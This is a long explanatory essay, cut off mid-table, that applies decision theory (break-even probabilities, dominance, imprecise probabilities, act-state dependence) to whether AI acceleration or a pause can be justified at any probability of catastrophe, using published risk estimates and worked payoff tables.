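# When AI strategy arguments that claim to hold at any probability of catastrophe are sound

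## What it means to say a strategy is right at any probability

People disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, and some look for arguments that don't depend on the answer. Such an argument recommends one strategy whatever the probability is. Some people defend acceleration, which means reaching more capable AI sooner than would otherwise happen, or refusing to slow down. Some defend a pause, a deliberate halt or delay in developing or deploying the most capable systems. Others want governments to build resilience, so that society can absorb whatever harm AI does. Acceleration and a pause can't both be right at every probability, but a sound argument for either would be very useful, because people who will never agree on the probability could still agree on what to do.

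### How far apart the estimates are

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could wipe out humanity, and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". The post, reprinted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith 2026), drew 42 million views in under a week. Less than a month later Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models, published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving 2026). He put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

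Other well-known figures put the risk higher or lower than these two. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said 10% to 20% in August 2026, that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, and that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, would say only that it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who started reading up on the subject this year, observes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position "in some circles", but says he is far too uncertain to argue for any position.

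Panels of forecasters give much lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a standing panel of experts, polled in May and June, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

Some of this gap comes from people forecasting different events. The institute's panel gave a 2% chance by 2050 to a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the same experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a threshold between these two, with harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and its experts put 18 of 24 risks above 10% by 2030.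 Forecasts also depend on assumptions about AI progress. The institute's panel gave a median chance of catastrophe by 2050 of 1% if AI advances slowly and 5% if it advances rapidly.

Forecasts also change as people repeat them. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restates it as "by 2030", a far more alarming forecast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a figure of up to 25%. Scribner describes it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as the chance of human extinction.

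Better definitions would not close the gap, though. In late 2022 the institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) tried to persuade each other. Both groups answered the same question about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and few participants changed their minds.

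### Whether the numbers have any grounding

Those tournament results are reported in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), which makes the fullest case that governments should ignore such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic and conclude that none is available for AI existential risk.

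One way to estimate a probability is induction from a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. A car insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of drivers in the same city. Extinction by AI has no such class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps predict whether someone will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work) or lose control of it.

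Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a model. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike without having observed one, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Nobody has a model like that for technical progress and government.

That leaves a forecaster's judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether to trust it. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows it equally well but never gives a forecast below 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade forecasts, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart. So nobody would notice if a forecaster habitually put one-in-a-million risks at 1%.

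This is a good argument about very small risks. It is less useful in a dispute between 1% and 50%, where the case has to rest on the objection about reference classes. That objection also applies to forecasts by AI models. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, and in September the median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the human experts' figure. But accuracy on questions that have since been resolved is weak evidence that a model can forecast an AI-caused catastrophe.

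Some of the people who give estimates agree with much of this. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Irving says of the 50% that "I'm not claiming precision", and uses the figure to signal that several of the most basic debates about AI remain open. Irving expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

Irving holds that "we will have to act despite the uncertainty" and calls for a pause now, while Narayanan and Kapoor hold that governments should refuse to restrict AI development, and that restrictions would probably raise the risk. A reader replied under their essay by asking how anyone can be confident that restrictions make the danger worse if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer, in effect, is that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept, so the burden of proof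 is on those who want limits, who must defend their numbers first. That is a respectable position in political philosophy, but it doesn't follow from anything about forecasting, and someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a risk on everybody else would put the burden on the companies.

Two camps know similarly little about the probability of catastrophe but support opposite policies. Not knowing the probability doesn't by itself determine a strategy, and a government that waits for better estimates has also chosen one. This is why an argument that doesn't depend on the probability looks so attractive.

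### Options, states and a train ticket

Decision theory has a few terms for such problems, which a train journey can illustrate. A consultant is travelling to a meeting that the client may cancel, and the railway sells four kinds of ticket.

| Ticket | Cost if the meeting goes ahead | Cost if the client cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Advance, no refund | $40 | $40 |
| Half-refund | $50 | $25 |
| Flexible, full refund | $60 | $0 |
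| Bought on the day, if needed | $75 | $0 |

The tickets are the options, the actions the consultant could take. The columns are the states, the ways the world might be that affect how well the options turn out. Each cell holds an outcome, which is what happens if the consultant takes a given option in a given state.

An option's expected value is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the chance of cancellation is 25%, the flexible ticket costs $60 three times in four and nothing otherwise, which averages $45. The advance ticket costs $40 regardless, so it is the better buy. If the chance is 50%, the flexible ticket averages $30 and becomes the better buy. The two tickets cost the same on average when 60 × (1 − *p*) = 40, where *p* is the chance of cancellation. The solution, *p* = 1/3, is called the break-even probability for that pair of options.

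A consultant who has visited this client fifty times can estimate *p* fairly well by counting the cancellations. Suppose instead that the client is new, and that one colleague puts *p* at 10% while another puts it at 60%. Neither has a record to go on, and one of them also doubts that the railway pays its refunds. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to results.

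Deep uncertainty doesn't always affect which option is best. Colleagues who say 10% and 60% are on opposite sides of the break-even point, so they should buy different tickets. Colleagues who say 40% and 90% are just as far apart, but if they are choosing between the advance and the flexible ticket, they should both buy the flexible one. In AI policy, the options are things like a pause or acceleration, and the possible states might include one where people can keep control of superintelligence and one where they can't. The hope behind "right at any probability" is that people who disagree about how likely these states are should still choose the same option, as the second pair of colleagues should.

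### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"This strategy is right whatever the probability" can mean at least four things. From strongest to weakest:

1. The option is best in every state.
2. The option is best at every probability.
3. The option is best over a stated range of probabilities, or on one side of a threshold.
4. The option is acceptable over a wide range of probabilities.

An option is best in every state if, whichever state occurs, no alternative does better. If the railway sold only the flexible ticket and the on-the-day ticket, the flexible one would meet this test, because it costs the same when the client cancels and $15 less when the meeting goes ahead. Its average cost would then be lower at any chance of cancellation below 100% and equal at 100%, so it would also be best at every probability. These first two claims are nearly the same, since an option that is best at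 every probability must be best at 0% and 100%, where the state is certain.

AI arguments that seem to claim a strategy is best at every probability usually give no number. "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that," wrote Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, and "might" covers every probability above zero. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, likewise attaches no probability to the view that over-regulation is a minuscule danger compared with under-regulation. Read literally, such a claim is very hard to defend. If the chance of disaster were one in a trillion, stopping would give up whatever good the technology does and add almost no safety. Mowshowitz allows for this, saying that a "damn good reason" could justify carrying on. An author who leaves out the number is probably relying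 on a threshold that seems too low to be worth stating, so the claim is about a range of probabilities.

Claims about a range of probabilities often use the word "even", and the range can run upward or downward from the number given. The claim that a pause is right even at a 1% chance of catastrophe covers 1% and everything above, while the claim that building superintelligence is right even at 90% covers 90% and everything below. Someone whose own estimate is 20% falls inside both ranges and gets opposite advice. People who make these two claims may agree exactly on the probability of catastrophe. They disagree about where the break-even point lies, and so about how bad extinction or a delay would be and how much good superintelligence would bring. Avoiding the dispute about probability therefore leaves a dispute about the value of the outcomes, which may be no easier to settle.

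wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes a claim of this type, that never developing superintelligence is "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has put numbers to a similar one. "Moderate" is doing a lot of work in that sentence. Until a reader knows whether it stops at 5% or at 40%, it is impossible to say which of the people quoted above the argument is supposed to persuade.

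An option can be acceptable over a wide range of probabilities without being the best at any of them, as the half-refund ticket shows. The advance ticket is cheaper on average when the probability of cancellation is below one third, and the flexible ticket is cheaper from one third upwards, so the half-refund ticket is never the best buy. A consultant whose firm will reimburse at most $50, and wants at least some of it back after a cancellation, might still buy the half-refund ticket and be content whether or not the trip is cancelled. The claim that an option is acceptable depends on the standard it has to meet and the range over which it meets it, so showing that another option would do better at 30% does not refute the claim.

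Narayanan and Kapoor end with a claim of this type. They want governments to choose policies that make sense under "a range of possible estimates" of the danger and that do more good than harm even if there is almost no danger. Advocates of "no-regret" policies say much the same. This standard compares a policy with doing nothing, so it leaves open whether another policy would help more. Narayanan and Kapoor single out only the bottom of the range. The reader who objected that uncertainty can support either side accepted the test and asked whether the policies should also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high.

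## Dominance: at least as good in every case

Decision theorists show that an option is best in every state, the strongest of the four claims, by comparing it with each rival in turn. One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. It strictly dominates the other if it is better in every state. "Dominance" without an adjective usually means the weak kind. The flexible train ticket weakly dominates the ticket bought on the day because the two tie after a cancellation and the flexible ticket is better otherwise. If on-the-day passengers also had to pay a $5 booking fee that the railway kept after a cancellation, the flexible ticket would strictly dominate.

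We can reject a dominated option without assigning any probabilities, because switching to the option that dominates it never makes the outcome worse. For this reason, Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, removes all dominated options before considering anyone's beliefs.

### Why "every state" and "every probability" are the same test

Number the states from 1 to *n* and give them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, which add up to 1. Let *a*ᵢ be the value of option A's outcome in state *i*, and *b*ᵢ the value of option B's. The difference between their expected values is

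EV(A) − EV(B) = *p*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *p*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + … + *p*ₙ(*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ)

Option A's expected value is at least as high as option B's under every assignment of probabilities to the states if and only if A is at least as good as B in every state.

If A is at least as good in every state, then no bracket is negative. No probability is negative either, so the sum can't be negative. If A is worse in some state *k*, then assigning all the probability to that state reduces the sum to *a*ₖ − *b*ₖ, which is negative, so B is better under that assignment.

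The second half of the proof uses the case of someone who is certain which state will occur, but the argument still works if nobody is ever certain. Suppose A is 60 points worse than B in state *k* and never more than 20 points better anywhere else. Then B has the higher expected value whenever the probability of *k* is above 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. An advocate of A who concedes that such a state exists has to explain why its probability is low enough, so their argument then holds only for a range of probabilities.

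The proof makes three assumptions. Both options face the same list of states, exactly one of which will occur. Each outcome has a single value that everyone accepts. The same probabilities weight A's values and B's, which is right only if choosing A over B doesn't change the probabilities of the states. Troffaes calls this last assumption "act-state independence" and adopts it for simplicity. It is a strong assumption in AI policy, where the speed of development may affect the chance that things go well.

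The proof depends only on how the outcomes rank within each state, not on how much better one is than another. People who can't agree whether extinction is ten times or a million times worse than a delay can therefore still agree that one option dominates. This makes dominance very persuasive where it exists. But when two AI strategies both have serious defenders, one will rarely dominate the other, because the defenders of the dominated strategy would have to be making a plain mistake or considering different states or values.

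### Going now or pausing for five years

An invented example shows what happens without dominance. In one state, alignment is easy, meaning that today's methods are enough to make superintelligence pursue what people intend. In the other, alignment is hard and those methods fail. The options are "go now", which means building superintelligence as soon as possible, and a "five-year pause", during which every company stops training more capable models under a treaty that governments enforce and everyone obeys.

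| Option | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | 100 | 0 |
| Five-year pause | 90 | 60 |

A score of 100 stands for the best outcome and 0 for human extinction. If alignment is easy, the pause loses 10 points because people get cures and wealth five years later. If alignment is hard, the pause scores 60, assuming five years of research would often, but not always, solve the problem.

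Neither option dominates, so by the theorem neither is right at every probability. Let *p* be the chance that alignment is hard. Going now has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*), and the pause has an expected value of 90(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, or 90 − 30*p*. These are equal when 100 − 100*p* = 90 − 30*p*, which gives *p* = 1/7, or about 14.3%. The pause is better above that probability, and going now is better below it. Under the table's payoffs, the pause is better if *p* is 50%, the same figure as Irving's estimate of the chance that everyone dies, and going now is better if *p* is 5%, the same figure as the expert panel's estimate of a catastrophe by 2100.

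The same calculation works for any two options and two states. Let *c* be what the cautious option costs when the danger turns out not to be real, and *g* what it gains when the danger is real. The two options break even when the expected cost, *c*(1 − *p*), equals the expected gain, *gp*, so

break-even probability = *c* / (*c* + *g*)

In the table, *c* is 10 and *g* is 60, so the break-even probability is 10/70. For the advance and flexible train tickets, *c* is $20 and *g* is $40, which gives the one third found earlier. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of *c* to *g*, so multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change it. If *c* is zero and *g* is positive, the break-even probability is zero and the cautious option dominates.

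In this table, raising someone's probability of catastrophe from 10% to 20% reverses what they should do, but raising it further to 90% has no effect. A higher estimate of the danger therefore doesn't always change whether to pause, though disputes about pausing often treat it as settling the matter.

### When the evidence leaves a range

Many people would refuse to name a single *p*. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought they could be right to refuse, because a precise figure may be "unwarranted and arbitrary" when the evidence is poor (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). They can instead use a set of probabilities containing every assignment that the evidence leaves open. The encyclopedia's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. One option then clearly beats another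 if every member gives the first a higher expected value.

If the pause leads at both ends of a range of probabilities, it leads everywhere between them. Its lead over going now is (90 − 30*p*) − (100 − 100*p*), or 70*p* − 10. This is a straight line in *p*, so its lowest value over any interval is at one of the ends. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any probability from 20% to 50%. The pause leads by 4 points at 20% and by 25 points at 50%, so it leads throughout. With more than two states, the set of probabilities may be a polygon or a solid with flat faces, in which case it is enough to check the corners.

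Dominance has to be checked by comparing the options at each probability, because their ranges of scores can overlap even when one option always leads. As the probability rises from 20% to 50%, going now falls from 80 points to 50, and the pause falls from 84 to 75. The pause leads by 4 points at 20% and by 25 at 50%, though the overlap between the two ranges could make the comparison look too close to call. Troffaes discusses a rule that compares ranges in this way, called interval dominance, and shows that it can rule out fewer options than a direct comparison does.

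Now suppose the probability of catastrophe ranges from 10% to 20%. The pause's expected value is 3 points lower than the alternative's at 10% and 4 points higher at 20%. The committee members disagree, and comparing expected values doesn't settle which option is better.

One response is to look for more evidence. Say a new experiment produces a result three times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, so a member at 10% moves to 25% and a member at 20% moves to about 43%. Every member now favours the pause. But this only works if the initial range was limited. If the set includes everything from 0% to 100%, the members at 0% and 100% stay there whatever the evidence, and the members in between still fill the whole range. The *Imprecise Probabilities* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem under the name "belief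 inertia". Somebody who insists on a strategy that is right at every probability has adopted this full range, so only dominance can satisfy them, and no experiment that leaves both states possible will help.

Another response is to decide anyway, by a weaker standard. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, describe a policymaker who may want a choice she can convince others is right, or may settle for one that nobody can convince her is wrong. They match the stricter standard with unanimity, under which one option is at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high at every probability in the set. They match the looser standard with a worst-case rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected value over the set. For probabilities between 10% and 20%, the lowest expected value is 80 for going now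 and 84 for the pause, so the worst-case rule favours the pause even though some committee members would go now.

Gilboa and colleagues compare the two standards to criminal and civil law. A criminal court that can't establish guilt acquits by default, while a civil court has no such obvious default and must still find for someone. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who want limits on AI about the burden of proof, and that is a disagreement about which default to use. The choice of default decides the outcome when the probabilities don't settle the matter, and it needs its own argument.

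The worst-case rule can recommend a pause without an estimate of probability, but only by adopting a policy of extreme caution. If the set of probabilities runs from 0% to 100%, an option's lowest expected value is its score in its worst state, which is 60 for the pause and 0 for going now. The rule would still favour the pause if the pause scored 2 and 1 instead of 90 and 60. By the break-even formula, such a pause has the higher expected value only if the chance that alignment is hard is above 98/99, or about 99%. Anyone who rejects such extreme caution can therefore reject the recommendation without making a mistake about probability.

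### A compromise that is never the best option

With three or more options, people disagree even about which ones a committee should rule out. For example, a foundation could spend its whole budget preparing for a world where alignment is easy, spend it all preparing for one where alignment is hard, or split the money and lose some of it to duplicated effort.

| Option | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
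|---|---|---|
| All on easy | 100 | 0 |
| All on hard | 0 | 100 |
| Split | 45 | 45 |

The split is never the best option. If *p* is the chance that alignment is hard, the other two options are worth 100(1 − *p*) and 100*p*. These add up to 100, so at least one of them is always worth 50 or more, while the split is worth 45.

Yet neither rival beats the split at every probability. The split is better than "all on easy" when *p* is above 55%, and better than "all on hard" when *p* is below 45%. The same is true of the half-refund train ticket. The advance ticket is cheaper than the half-refund ticket only when the chance of cancellation is below 40%, and the flexible ticket is cheaper only when that chance is above about 29%.

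If a committee's members hold every probability of catastrophe from 0% to 100%, it should keep the split under a rule called maximality but reject it under a stricter rule called E-admissibility. Maximality rules out an option only if a single rival has a higher expected value at every probability in the set, and none of the three options has such a rival. E-admissibility rules out any option that isn't best at some probability in the set, which includes the split.

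Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends E-admissibility using this example, with 45 subtracted from every score. He argues that someone undecided between several probabilities keeps each of them as a possible basis for choice, and none of them supports the split. He also objects that maximality ignores relevant information. If the split's score rises from 45 to 55, it becomes the best option for anyone whose probability is between 45% and 55%. That change seems important, but maximality gives the same verdict in both cases because the committee still disagrees about each pair of options.

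Peter Walley, whose 1991 book did much to establish the field of imprecise probabilities, takes the other side and accepts maximality. He points out that the two rules agree if the decision-maker can also choose at random among the options. A foundation that tossed a fair coin between "all on easy" and "all on hard" would have an expected value of 50 at every probability, which is higher than the split's. Levi replies that such mixtures are seldom available. That seems right for most large policies, since few governments would decide at random whether to halt an industry. If decision-makers would never choose at random, the expected value of doing so is not a reason to rule out an option they might choose.

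Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, so the dispute doesn't affect a two-way argument about pausing. It does matter when a compromise such as the split is also an option. Every committee member ranks the split second, except those between 45% and 55%, who rank it last. Divided groups often settle on such options. Maximality permits the split and E-admissibility forbids it, but neither rule makes it the right answer.

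The worst-case rule requires the split. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, work through a nearly identical case with probabilities from 25% to 75%. Over that range, each of the foundation's all-or-nothing options could be worth as little as 25, so the split, at a guaranteed 45, has the best worst case. Levi would let the worst case decide only among options that are already best at some probability, which excludes the split. So whether a middle course is the "robust" choice under uncertainty depends on which rule is used. Troffaes applies several rules to a single example with six options. E-admissibility leaves three of them, maximality four and interval dominance five. The worst-case rule chooses just one option, which is not the best at any probability.

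Judging policies one at a time can also lead a government to reject proposals that would together dominate doing nothing. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrated this problem with a pair of bets. Suppose one proposal gains 15 points if alignment is easy and loses 10 if it is hard, while another loses 10 if alignment is easy and gains 15 if it is hard. Neither dominates doing nothing, so a government that demands dominance would reject each proposal as it came up. But the two together gain 5 points in both states, so they strictly dominate doing nothing. Elga took this as an objection to using sets of probabilities at all. Levi's answer to a similar worry of Walley's is more convincing. He says that someone who expects to face both choices should consider them together. Anyone looking for policies that hold up in every state should therefore test packages as well as single measures.

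### When people value the outcomes differently

So far we have varied the probabilities and kept the scores fixed. Suppose a supporter of the pause thinks nothing is lost by waiting five years, since the benefits of superintelligence will arrive anyway and last for millions of years. She scores the pause at 100 if alignment is easy and 60 if it is hard. On her scores the pause dominates going now, so changing her probabilities would not change her choice.

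A small change in one score undoes this dominance. Someone who counts the people who would die during those five years of diseases that AI could have cured might score the pause at 99 when alignment is easy. The break-even probability is then 1/61, or 1.6%. At a score of 90 it is 14.3% again, and at 60 it is 40%. The dominance argument was valid, but it depended on a judgement that the delay does no harm at all, which other people need not share.

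Different values can reverse which option dominates. Someone who fears that enforcing a treaty would create a permanent worldwide tyranny, and thinks that worse than extinction, might score the pause below zero when alignment is hard. If he also agrees that the pause scores 10 points lower than going now when alignment is easy, going now dominates. These two people could accept the same predictions about what each option leads to, and each could claim to be right at any probability.

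When neither option dominates, people who agree on the probabilities and on the ranking of outcomes can still have reason to choose differently, because they may disagree about how much better one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker likes being dry and unencumbered best, carrying the umbrella next, and getting wet least. If these outcomes score 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If they score 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected value of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

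Levi's framework can represent this kind of dispute. He allows a set of acceptable values alongside the set of probabilities, and pairs every member of one with every member of the other. A claim then has to hold for every pairing, which is a much harder test than holding for every probability.

Two people can both support an option that does not dominate. Suppose Ana puts the chance that alignment is hard at 50% and accepts the original scores, which gives 75 for the pause and 50 for going now. Ben puts the chance at 1% but thinks the delay does no harm, which gives 99.6 for the pause and 99 for going now. If Ben convinced Ana that the chance is 1%, and Ana convinced Ben that the delay does some harm, as in her scores, they would both favor going now, because his probability and her scores together give 89.7 for the pause and 99 for going now.

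They also cannot always solve this by compromising. The *Imprecise Probabilities* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish published in 1989 about groups whose members differ in both their probabilities and their values. If such a group wants a single probability assignment and a single set of values that respect every preference its members share, it has to adopt all of one member's probabilities and values.

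## When the choice changes the odds

When act-state independence fails, the choice changes the probabilities of the states. An option can then be better in every state and still be the worse choice.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965, in a section titled "Dominance, and a Fallacy". A country is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons. If war comes, it will be less destructive without them. If peace lasts, life will be better without the danger of nuclear accidents. Not arming is therefore better in both cases, and its supporters don't have to say how much better.

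Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, puts numbers on the example and assumes that a rival country will follow the first one's lead:

| Option | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Someone who believes in deterrence might put the chance of war at 10% if both countries arm and 80% if both disarm. Arming then has an expected value of −100 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9, or −10, and disarming has −50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2, or −30. Arming scores lower than disarming both in war and in peace, but it has the higher expected value because it makes peace much more likely. With these scores, that is true whenever arming cuts the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points.

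Jeffrey says the argument for disarming lacks a premise, namely that the probabilities of war and peace "are the same, no matter which act is performed". If that premise holds, the dominant act is the better one. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post that quotes this passage, also reports a way to repair the argument. A supporter of disarmament can concede that nuclear weapons deter deliberate attacks but add that they make accidental war more likely. If the two effects cancel out, the premise holds. But the supporter then has to estimate both effects, and the argument was attractive because it avoided such estimates.

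In another of Titelbaum's examples, a student reasons that he will either pass an exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort either way. The mistake is easy to see because studying clearly affects whether he passes. It is harder to notice when people disagree about whether the choice affects the outcome, as they do about AI.

### Acceleration looks better in both columns

Suppose the options are to accelerate AI development or to pause it for five years with every company complying, and the states are catastrophe and no catastrophe.

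| Option | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | 5 |
| Pause | 90 | 0 |

Accelerating strictly dominates. If there is no catastrophe, it brings people the benefits of AI sooner. If there is one, they at least enjoy some of the benefits first, which is why accelerating scores 5 in that case.

Now suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if we accelerate and 10% if we pause, because pausing gives researchers more time to make the systems safe. Accelerating has an expected value of 100 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.3, or 71.5. Pausing has an expected value of 90 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1, or 81, so it is the better choice by 9.5 points.

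How large an effect on the odds does it take to reverse the verdict? Let *b* be the chance of catastrophe under the pause and *d* the amount that accelerating adds to it. The expected value of accelerating minus that of the pause is

100 − 95(*b* + *d*) − (90 − 90*b*) = 10 − 5*b* − 95*d*

If accelerating adds 5 percentage points or less, this is positive whatever *b* is, so accelerating is better. If it adds more than about 10.5 points, accelerating is always worse. In between, the answer depends on *b*. An advocate of acceleration can therefore still use the table, but only by also claiming that accelerating adds very little risk.

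A single estimate of the chance of catastrophe is often not enough to decide between acceleration and a pause. Someone who puts the chance at 12% with acceleration and 1% with a pause should choose the pause, which has an expected value of 89.1 against 88.6 for acceleration. If another person's estimates are 50% with acceleration and 48% with a pause, acceleration is the better choice, by 52.5 to 46.8. The second person is far more worried about AI but thinks a pause would barely reduce the risk.

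An option can even look better in every column without improving anything. Suppose there are five equally likely futures, worth 100, 100, 100, 40 and 0 if we pause, and anything below 30 counts as a catastrophe. Accelerating only lowers the 40 to 20, which turns that future into a catastrophe. The average future without a catastrophe rises from 85 to 100, and the average catastrophe rises from 0 to 10. Acceleration scores higher in both columns, though it has only made one future worse. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, describes the same effect in medicine. When doctors get better at detecting an illness, some people move from the "healthy" group to the "ill" group. Average lifespan appears to rise in both groups, even if treatment is no better than before.

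### Choosing states that the decision can't affect

The apparent dominance disappears if the states describe what would happen under each option.

| Option | Safe either way | Catastrophe only if we accelerate | Catastrophe only if we pause | Catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Pause | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The outcomes are the same as before, but the pause is now 85 points better in the second column. If the four columns have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 0% and 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 30% under acceleration and 10% under a pause, and the expected values are again 71.5 and 81. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) calls states of this kind "dependency hypotheses". Each one specifies how the things the decision-maker cares about depend on what she does.

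Redrawing a table's columns can usually make dominance appear or disappear, so finding it in one table proves little. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, say dominance reasoning is safe if the states can be divided so that the choice doesn't affect their probabilities and one option still dominates. The choice affects the probabilities of "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but not those of "alignment is easy" and "alignment is hard", because how hard the problem is doesn't depend on how fast companies work. A pause changes the chance of solving a hard problem in time, and that belongs in the scores, as in the earlier example of going now or pausing.

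Very few arguments for acceleration could hold whatever the odds are and however the choice affects them. An option's expected value always lies between its worst outcome and its best. If nothing is known about the odds under either option, accelerating might be certain to lead to its worst outcome, worth 5, and pausing certain to lead to its best, worth 90. Option A is sure to do at least as well as option B only if A's worst outcome is no worse than B's best. This comparison of whole ranges, called interval dominance, is exactly the right test here, although it was needlessly crude when both options faced the same odds.

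An advocate of acceleration would have to hold that a catastrophe after accelerating is at least as good as a pause that goes perfectly. An advocate of a pause would have to hold the same with the two options reversed. Hardly anyone believes either, so a usable argument has to include some claim about how much the choice changes the odds.

### Causes and mere signs

Philosophers disagree about whether Jeffrey's missing premise should rule out every correlation between acts and states, or only cases where the act influences the state.

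Pearl traces the question back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 described a businessman thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle. Jeffrey later changed the election to one for mayor and supposed that buying the property would help the Democrat's chances. If the businessman thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city, buying could be a terrible deal before the election even though it would be a good deal afterward, whoever had won.

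Pearl's repaired principle applies only if the state is equally probable under both acts, where "under" means that someone deliberately performs the act. In Pearl's notation, for acts *f* and *g* and a state *B*, the condition is

*P*(*B* | do(*f*)) = *P*(*B* | do(*g*))

This condition allows acts and states to be correlated for other reasons. A case invented by the philosopher Robert Nozick, and retold by Schmidtz and Wright, shows why it should. Joe doesn't know whether his father is Stu or Tom. Stu died of a hereditary disease that is genetically linked to a liking for academic work. Joe would prefer to be an academic, but becoming an athlete would be some evidence that Tom is his father and that he will escape the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for this reason, since Joe's choice can't change who his father is.

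Causal decision theorists agree with Nozick. Under Joyce's version, people should choose acts that cause good outcomes, even if those acts are signs of bad outcomes that they don't cause. Evidential decision theorists instead weight each outcome by its probability given that the person performs the act, whatever explains the connection. On their theory, Joe should take up athletics if he fears the disease enough. Schwarz reports in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that philosophers have argued for more than fifty years, without agreeing, about the best-known case of this kind, which Nozick published in 1969. In his later chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey questioned whether such cases are real decisions at all. He suggested that if a gene already largely settles what someone will do, they are discovering their decision more than making it.

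The dominance argument for acceleration fails under both theories. People who think a pause would lower the risk usually think it would do so by giving researchers more time, so the pause would cause the lower risk, not just be a sign of it. The theories can lead to different choices when a decision-maker faces a rival who thinks in much the same way.

### Whatever rivals do, go faster

The race argument is a dominance argument whose states are a rival's possible actions. A country that goes faster gets ahead if its rival slows down and avoids falling behind if its rival speeds up, so it should go faster whatever the rival does. AI companies can argue the same way about one another.

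The argument is valid for some payoffs. In the table below, going slow means delaying the most capable models to spend longer on safety, and the scores rate how good each outcome is for one country.

| Option | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Go slow | 80 | 20 |
| Go fast | 100 | 60 |

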